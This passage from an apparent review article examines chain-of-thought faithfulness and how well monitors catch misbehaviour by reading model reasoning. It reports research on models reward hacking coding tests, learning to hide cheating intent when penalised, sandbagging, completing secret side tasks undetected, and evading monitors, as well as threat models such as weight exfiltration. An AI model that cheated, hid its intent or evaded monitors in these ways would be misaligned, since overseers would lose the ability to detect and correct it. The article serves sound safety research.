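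Forced answers partly meet this objection because they come from the model's own output. At the start of R1's MMLU chains, when the forced answer and the probe disagreed, the forced answer matched the final choice more often. R1 would have given those answers if interrupted. As the Python example shows, that doesn't mean it would have kept them after finding a reason to change.

An attempted replication, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), was inconclusive. It did not find that answers could be read early in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, but its probe covered only 64 tokens at a time and one of its planned controls failed. The paper does not claim to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who had themselves found answers harder to read early in small models than in the full R1.

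Li and colleagues trained probes to detect features of a model's security analysis, such as whether it had identified a vulnerability, from internal states recorded while the model reread its own analysis. The probes did well, but classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting information already in the text. Blocking the direction in the internal states that one probe relied on changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests but does not establish that the verdict depended on that direction.

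Researchers can also push a model's internal states along a probe's direction, a method called steering, to see whether the decision changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call an outside tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning tokens. Steering reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

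The evidence on question answering differs between ordinary and reasoning models. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues could predict most final answers before the chain began and flip more than half of them by steering. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering had a negligible effect on the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, even on a set of questions about anachronisms where a probe accurately predicted its answers in advance. The paper suggests that reasoning models settle more of their answers in the chain.

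### Do larger models depend more on their steps?

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models mostly depended less on the chain of thought. On seven of their eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter one to change its answer after reasoning. Xin reports the opposite for tracking four letters through a list of swaps.

Xin replaced one arrangement of letters in a partly written solution with a different, equally possible one and let the model continue. A model that worked from the altered line would reach a predictable wrong answer, while one that had kept track of the letters internally could return to the true answer. The table shows some of the 25 models, with reasoning mode turned off in those that had one.

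| Model | Followed the altered line to the end | Returned to the true arrangement | Went wrong in another way | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 3% | 55% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Base models with 4 billion or more parameters gave nearly the same results as their post-trained versions. Across all 25 models, how often a model followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy on the steps before it. Xin concludes that larger models depend more on what they write, mainly because they are more capable.

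Taken alone, the first column supports that conclusion, but the other columns suggest a simpler one. Small models mostly made new mistakes and hardly ever returned to the true arrangement, which they would have done if they had another way to find it. A model that always works from the line above and gets each swap right 95% of the time will follow an edit correctly through 12 more swaps only 54% of the time. Xin tried to allow for this by counting only problems on which the model's steps had been correct up to the edit, and the trend remained, but that check doesn't account for mistakes after the edit. The data show that capable models relied almost completely on the written line, but not whether small models relied on it any less.

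Task difficulty explains most of the disagreement with Lanham and colleagues. Their 175-billion-parameter model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly without a chain, so its answers were unlikely to change after reasoning. Xin's models, by contrast, had to write out any list of four or more swaps. Lanham and colleagues also found that answers to addition problems changed less with easier sums and with larger models.

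They measured how often the answer changed when the model reasoned, but a small model may keep giving the same answer simply because it favours a particular option. Xin recounts that *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrected for this preference in three families of models. Small models then looked far less unfaithful, but the corrected measure correlated closely with accuracy, so it may not measure faithfulness at all.

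The kind of edit also matters. Xin cites work by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models were better at recovering from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning. A model can catch a false sum by looking back at the problem, but to catch a false arrangement of letters, it would have to redo every swap. A model that corrects the sum and follows the arrangement may therefore be using the text carefully in both cases.

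A larger model will therefore tend to need its chain less on a given question, but may still depend on it fully on questions near the limit of its ability. Xin's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest had reached the top of the scale. Xin expects dependence on the shortest chains to fall as models get better at solving two-swap problems without writing anything.

### Words that matter without being true

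A chain of thought can carry out the computation without mentioning what led to it. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made a distilled R1 model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasingly long openings of the chain, adding one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations from each opening.

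The model chose the professor's answer more often as researchers copied more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices about which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, the copied sentences themselves pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but none of them named the professor.

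A sentence in the reasoning can affect a decision without showing why the model wrote it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on each CV to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed the model strongly towards rejection. The names changed which kinds of sentence it tended to write, but such biases almost never appear in the reasoning. An employer could confirm that the remark about overqualification affected the decision by deleting it and running the model again. The employer would need to change the name to find out whether another candidate with the same CV would have received the same remark.

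## How well can a monitor catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning?

A monitor can catch a coding model cheating even when the chain of thought leaves a lot out. If the model writes that the tests check only five dates, so it will return those five answers and skip the calculation, that sentence is enough to reveal the cheating. It is harder for an employer to tell whether a candidate's name affected a decision, because the chain of thought would have to include every influence, and it rarely does.

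*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without ever writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain isn't completely faithful, because it skips a step the model used, but a monitor that knows basic multiplication can still follow it. A chain can also contain the relevant fact in a form the monitor can't understand. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than a story the model tells about its reasoning. Such a scratchpad can show what the model was working on even if it has gaps.

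Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why misbehaviour might show up in a model's written reasoning. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, and models also tend to write them out when they don't need to. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The second reason is less dependable, because training could remove the habit, or a model could suppress it if it detected that its reasoning was being read.

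### Cheating on coding tests

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) announced a study by Baker and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat during training. The model earned rewards for writing code that passed a set of tests, but it sometimes passed without solving the problem, for instance by making the test program stop early and report success.

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. Its recall, the share of cheating runs it flagged, was 95% when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

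A monitor that sees only code has to work out whether the code solves the problem, which may be too hard for a model weaker than the one that wrote it. Understanding a sentence in the reasoning that describes a shortcut is much easier. This matters because developers may want to use a weaker model they trust to check a stronger one they don't.

Nobody had told the model to cheat, so the study is better evidence about real misbehaviour than many later tests. But the model had little reason to hide its plans. When OpenAI penalised it for thoughts about cheating, it mostly learned to conceal its intent and kept cheating. Reasoning helps a monitor most when the actions look ordinary, which is also when misleading reasoning does the most damage. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning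 is the main clue.

### One score for two kinds of mistake

A monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging every run. To prevent this, OpenAI's researchers score monitors with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) writes as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is also called recall. The true negative rate is the share of honest runs that the monitor leaves unflagged. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that flags 90 of those and clears 882 of the 900 honest runs has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.98, and their product is 0.88.

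| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An ordinary average of the two rates would give 0.50 to a monitor that flags everything. The product gives it zero.

The score weights the two kinds of mistake equally, although one can do much more harm than the other. A monitor with rates of 0.98 and 0.90 would also score 0.88, but it would raise 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 honest runs, compared with 200 for the monitor in the table. Whether that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms do little harm if the system can easily discard the suspicious action and have the model try again. If a person has to investigate each alarm, 1,000 may be far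 too many.

### Thirteen evaluations

The broadest set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., ICML 2026). It contains 13 evaluations of three types, across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

| Type | How researchers know the right answer | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and measure how the answers change | Whether the change influenced the answer |
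| Process | Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems it requires | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | They can measure the property in the output, such as cheating on a coding task | Whether the output has that property |

Intervention tests need a special way of counting true positives, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose a model says that Saturn has the shortest day in 20% of attempts, and in 80% when the prompt adds that a professor favours Saturn. If the model would still reach Saturn without the professor's influence in at most 20% of attempts, the hint must account for at least this share of the Saturn answers:

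R = (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

The monitor's true positive rate is 1 if it detects the hint's influence in at least 75% of the Saturn answers, no matter which ones. If it detects the influence in only 60%, the rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one from attempts without the hint and one from attempts with it. If the monitor correctly clears 100% of the first group and 81% of the second, the true negative rate is √(1.00 × 0.81) = 0.90, and g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

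In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models and three others whose full reasoning they could read, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, and judged most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. Monitorability was very low on the clearest exception, Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Young had similarly found that models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

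Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues had found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer, but their comparison mixed easy and hard questions. Guan and colleagues varied the effort setting on the same set of tests, so their result is better evidence of how reasoning length affects monitoring. The comparison is still imperfect, because a hint may influence answers to different questions at different effort levels.

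In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger ones might behave differently. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show how well monitors can read the newest models' reasoning.

Stronger monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only a list of actions, which gave it less to analyse.

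Monitors also improved when the researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, and it wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors gained more from reading that new chain than from reading only the reply, so the models evidently revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. Asking several times helped further. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but a developer could ask follow-up questions only when a run already looks suspicious.

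### A smaller model that writes more

Larger models tend to depend less on their chains of thought to answer a given question, so a smaller model that solves the same problem usually has to write out more of its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

OpenAI trained a family of models of increasing size, with the largest using about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. When two models had similar scores on standard tests, a smaller model reasoning at high effort was often easier to monitor than a larger one reasoning at low effort.

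The table uses invented numbers to show the choice a developer would face. The large model costs four units per token and the small one costs one.

| Option | Tokens written | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 4,000 | 70% |
| Large model, medium effort | 2,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| Small model, high effort | 8,000 | 8,000 | 72% |

A developer starting from the first row can double its spending in two ways. The large model at medium effort gives the best accuracy, while the small model is three points less accurate but produces four times as much text for the monitor to read. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation, lost capability or both that a developer may have to accept to make monitoring easier.

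The small model may also take longer to answer, and the comparison left out waiting time. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model that matches a larger one on familiar mathematics might do worse than it on unfamiliar work, which would raise the tax.

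### Harm that takes working out

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest when the model can't do the harmful task without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, probably require more planning than a Transformer can do without writing. If the model still writes in ordinary language, a monitor should be able to read the plan.

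Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this argument in July 2025 in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Like METR, they suspected that the hints in earlier cue tests were too easy, so they ran similar tests with hints that took several steps of reasoning to decode. The models wrote out the decoding in their chains of thought, and monitors detected it almost perfectly.

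They also tested models that were trying to hide their actions. The models succeeded only with substantial help, such as detailed advice written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. METR's experiments with difficult hints had a similar outcome, and its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

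The experiments support the claim that a model has to write down reasoning it can't do internally. The argument for monitoring also depends on harmful behaviour requiring such reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues don't settle whether it does. An AI system with wide access to a company's computers might do serious damage with one short command. As models get better at reasoning without writing, fewer harmful tasks will require a visible plan. Even on a hard task, a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

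For these reasons, a developer needs to measure what its model can do without written reasoning before relying on the argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a requirement for any safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought and that the chain remains monitorable.

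### The patient's sex

A model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this on a difficult medical task. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient, including laboratory results, medication and sex.

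The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a patient case. They counted the chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis when made to answer immediately. They scored a fact only in cases where including it raised the success rate by more than eight percentage points, and only if there were more than five such cases.

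The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never gave either as a reason for the diagnosis. These minimum shares come from the same formula as the Saturn example. For instance, if a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40.5% when it doesn't, the share is (50 − 40.5) / 50 = 19%. On a second medical task with 48 possible conditions, the chains also often omitted the influence of age and sex.

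Another model judged whether each chain used a fact in its reasoning or just repeated it from the prompt. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of the judge's labels. For each failure they reported, they also read ten of the omissions the judge had flagged and agreed with all ten, so grading errors probably don't explain the result.

Bürger and colleagues argue that "necessary" covers several different situations.

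| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to give immediately |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in a single step |
| 2 | Processing the influence the monitor is looking for | Age slightly biases many steps that are mainly about something else |
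| 3 | Several consecutive steps mainly about that influence | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

The model might have added the patient's sex only at the last moment, which would put the omissions at level 1. To test this, the researchers took chains written without the fact and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the model's internal record of the chain unchanged, and had the model answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. The fact therefore had most of its influence on the reasoning as the model wrote it, which puts these failures at level 2 or above. Similarly, Macar and colleagues had found that the professor's hint gradually changed what a model wrote without appearing in the text.

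This doesn't contradict the experiments of Emmons and colleagues. Their hints took several steps to decode, which very likely puts those hints at level 3. Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become monitorable at that level if the influence requires enough steps, although they didn't test this. The necessity argument is therefore still well supported for elaborate plans, but it offers much less protection against a bias that affects many small judgements and never requires a plan.

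It is debatable whether a good chain should have mentioned the patient's sex. A doctor may compare a result with the normal range for women without writing that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues list such implicit use as one possible explanation for the omission, alongside a subtle bias and hidden reasoning about the fact. They assume that the chain should report any fact with a large enough effect. Their score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model could get full marks by claiming that every fact mattered.

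The experiments used harmless tasks and four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a frontier model would leave out an influence that led to serious misbehaviour. But they weaken the explanation that models omit hints only when they already have an answer to justify. On some ordinary hint questions, two of the smaller models gave the hinted answer only after writing a chain of thought, and the chain still didn't always report the hint's influence.

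### Misbehaviour on request

In many monitoring tests, researchers ask for the misbehaviour or set it up, for example by giving a model a harmful side task along with its main one, or a reason to do badly on a test. A model following such instructions naturally discusses them in its reasoning, and may have no tendency to hide anything. Its chain of thought could therefore be much easier to monitor than that of a model that misbehaves without such prompting.

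One practical reply is that researchers need many examples to estimate a detection rate, and well-trained models seldom misbehave spontaneously in a test. OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models become better behaved. It suggests relying more on neutral tests, such as identifying the theorem a model used, but acknowledges that nobody knows how well these predict failures in real use. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem by studying cheating that arose during training, though that covers only the kinds of misbehaviour a developer happens to find. Korbak and colleagues also suggest having a team try to defeat the monitor, since the greatest risks may come from people or models trying to avoid detection.

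Only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour, and their labels can be wrong. OpenAI's set includes coding tasks that are meant to be impossible without cheating. If a capable model finds an honest solution, it will be labelled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly clears it will be scored as wrong. Process tests have a similar weakness, because a model may find a valid method that the experts didn't list.

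Chance can distort the intervention tests. Suppose a hint has no effect, but the model happens to give the hinted answer in 15 of 30 attempts without the hint and 18 of 30 with it. The formula would still attribute at least 3 of the 18 answers to the hint, so a monitor that correctly reports no influence would get a true positive rate of zero.

Guan and colleagues found this problem in their own results. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and the score was measuring random variation. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts on each question to check that the intervention has a clear effect, and the rest to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass the check, they report no score. This rule removes the sandbagging results after about step 600, and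 the apparent decline disappears.

The correction also removes weak influences from the test. With 30 attempts on each side, 18 go into the check. If the model gives the hinted answer about half the time, the hint has to change that rate by about 31 percentage points to pass. Bürger and colleagues could study effects as small as eight points because they sampled thousands of chains, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. The standard tests may therefore miss the kind of influence that went unmentioned in the thyroid cases. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that the intervention score also ignores any influence that changes a model's reasoning without changing the outcome, such as a hint that makes it skip a check.

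The checks keep different questions for different models, so two models may in effect be scored on different tests. The rules for keeping questions also vary between papers, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI acknowledges that models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Even with these faults, a shared set of tests is more useful than each developer inventing its own. OpenAI has released most of its datasets and the code for calculating g-mean², and has added results for several older models to their published safety reports. Other developers have begun to use the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. It reports results from the intervention and process tests, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how well a monitor would catch either model cheating.

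## How does training change what models write in their reasoning?

A developer that catches a model planning to cheat could train it to stop writing such plans. Baker and colleagues tried this on their coding model after a monitor had caught most of its cheating by reading the model's reasoning. Penalizing the written plan is the most direct way for a developer to change a chain of thought, but rewarding the answer and training on examples from earlier models also change it.

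### Penalising the plan

Baker and colleagues lowered the model's reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training improved both the model's behavior and its performance. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent.

For example, a model might make four attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the penalty for writing about a cheat is also 1. The table shows each attempt's advantage under GRPO.

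| Attempt | Reward without the penalty | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |

Training reinforces cheating equally whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, unless there is a penalty for mentioning it. The penalty leaves only unmentioned cheating to be reinforced. An honest solution would earn just as much reward, but on a hard task the model may not produce one.

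The same arithmetic may explain why a little of this training helped. As long as nearly every cheating attempt includes an admission, penalizing admissions also penalizes cheating. As attempts without an admission become more common, the penalty applies to a smaller share of the cheating.

Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if they give up some performance. A developer can still use a monitor's findings to repair faulty tests, which removes the reward for cheating without putting pressure on the chain of thought. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems, it may end up selecting a model whose cheating the monitor can't detect. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings indirectly inform training. It says it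 looks for the root cause of a problem before fixing it, and keeps the training data for the fix separate from the tests and the monitors.

### Pressure on the answer

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward scores only the answer, because the model generates both with the same weights and GRPO reinforces or discourages them together. Suppose a grader sees only the final replies and marks down those that admit to a shortcut. Reasoning that mentions the shortcut makes such a reply more likely, so training against the reply also makes that reasoning less likely.

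The effect may be stronger when a model doesn't keep its reasoning separate from its reply. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users. Training that makes those replies more user-friendly could also make the private reasoning more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets.

Models can also pick up reasoning habits from earlier models. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training by having it imitate transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Training gave some of the oldest models an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that stops grading chains of thought could therefore still pass on habits that came from grading them years earlier.

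Nobody has published a good estimate of how much these indirect effects matter. In an appendix to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He attributes this largely to pressure from training on outputs, and thinks accidental grading of the reasoning contributed less.

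### Graders that saw the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they try not to reward or penalise the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to put optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. Both companies later found that some of their graders had nonetheless been given the chain of thought.

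| Developer and model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Graders saw the reasoning, apparently because the company had not settled whether to prevent this |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | An error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | A separate error exposed it in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
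| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | A grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts |

Anthropic's 8% came from three kinds of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The company doesn't know whether this significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. But on mathematics problems, the model did just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the exact wording probably didn't contain hidden useful information.

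A less reassuring result comes from SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a secret side task along with its main one. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of the transcripts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The grading error is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since it also affected Opus 4.6, though perhaps in a different share of episodes. Mythos Preview's greater capability may also have contributed, and the rate is still low.

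OpenAI discovered the error when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a draft of OpenAI's account. OpenAI's case that the error did little harm rests mainly on two findings: access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on its monitorability, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

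The reviewer, who mostly agrees with OpenAI, writes that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he felt when he learned of the error. His remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in an average. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be about 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). In a very large training run, that could still be enough to matter, because the model might learn never to mention the wish. The monitorability score would stay the same, since it doesn't measure how often a model volunteers such things.

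The reviewer puts the chance that the error suppressed signs of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning, at about 3%. OpenAI's staff told him that his scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The company had also run experiments in which grading the reasoning did not change various properties of it. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. They are good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but training might change rare admissions faster or more slowly.

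A developer can easily test for this kind of exposure by altering the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes. A Redwood Research post estimates that Anthropic could have set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. The post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer kept graders from seeing the reasoning, so they depend on the developer to check and publish the results.

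### Words that stop making sense

RLVR does little to keep a model's reasoning readable, even when no grader sees it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek found that a reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but lowered performance somewhat. This is a mild case, since bilingual people also mix languages. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found much stranger text, with fragments such as "Ear illusions" among remarks about finishing some code.

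According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a 2025 study by Jose found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing it considerably lowers their performance. Performance may drop even if the nonsense means nothing to the model, because deleting a passage also removes any intelligible result mixed in with it and leaves the model to continue from a chain with gaps, which it would never have written. When Jose compared repeated attempts at the same questions, he found no correlation between how readable the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. Models therefore seem to make some use of the text around these passages, but writing strangely doesn't appear to give them an advantage.

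*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* tries to prove that drift and performance are linked. It measures how far a model π has moved from human language as:

LD(π) = E<sub>x</sub>[ D<sub>KL</sub>( P<sup>HL</sup>(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P<sup>HL</sup> is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and very large if the model almost never writes something that people often write.

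The paper proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows LD to grow without limit, because the reward depends only on the answer, not the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, keeps LD below a fixed limit because the examples don't change. These results show what training permits, but not that a model which starts out writing English will stop. Many versions of RLVR also penalize the model for moving too far from the starting model.

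A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't imply, as the paper suggests it does, that developers can't make reasoning more monitorable without hurting performance, because LD counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. If people answer the train question with 11:05 in 90% of cases and 10:55 in the rest, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but gets the answer right more often, the difference in answers still adds to its LD.

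| Model's chance of answering 11:05 | LD |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the model's answers approach perfect accuracy, even though its reasoning stays word for word the same. The paper acknowledges that the drift can come entirely from the answers. It argues that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept the human reasoning and gave right answers would be using the words in a new sense. However, a model that gives right answers could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which people would rarely write on these problems but could easily read.

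The paper's experiments are more informative than its theorems. Models' chains of thought drifted further under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than under supervised fine-tuning when the task required behaviour that the base model couldn't already produce. Separate runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different ways of writing. If that holds for larger models, a developer couldn't rely on a model from one run to interpret a drifted chain of thought from another.

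Even grammatical reasoning can be hard for a weaker model to use. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of each trace and measured how often those models answered correctly. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for trace length barely changed the relationship.

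The paper's summary goes further and reports that the highest-performing models ranked lowest for helpfulness. That is true of gpt-oss-120b, which was the most accurate and ranked eleventh. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for helpfulness. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so the correlation can't show that training for accuracy makes reasoning less useful to others.

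### Changing the reasoning on request

Baker and colleagues' model learned to hide its intent over many rounds of training. A model that could hide its intent whenever it had a reason to would be a more immediate problem for monitors. OpenAI's March 2026 study measured a related ability, CoT controllability, by telling models what their reasoning could contain.

The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and programming. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain relevant words, writing only in lower case, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model followed the instruction.

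The study tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the reasoning raised scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised scores on the instructions used for the optimisation, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

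Larger models in two open-weight families scored somewhat higher, although the effect tapered off with size. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained this way on mathematics ended with less than a tenth of its initial score.

Length could account for part of both declines. If a model obeys an instruction in 99% of its sentences, it has an 82% chance of obeying throughout a chain of 20 sentences but less than a 1% chance throughout a chain of 500, even though its control over each sentence is the same. Reinforcement learning often lengthens chains, so the OLMo result may partly reflect longer text. Longer chains still help a monitor that needs only one revealing sentence, because the model has more chances to write one.

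Low controllability scores are only indirect support for monitoring. Avoiding a word is an artificial task, and a model might find it easier or harder to leave out a plan. The scores also measure what a model can do when asked, but training pressure could remove certain statements from its reasoning without the model deciding to hide them. OpenAI similarly warns that direct optimisation could still damage monitorability. It doesn't know why controllability is so low or whether it will stay that way. It said it would report the scores for new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which later turned out to be one of the models whose reasoning a grader had read.

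### When training helps the monitor

Training for correct answers can also make reasoning easier to monitor, as OpenAI had seen early in two large reinforcement learning runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested when this happens by training two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of data. The researchers rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions.

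The table shows changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and several sets of test questions.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
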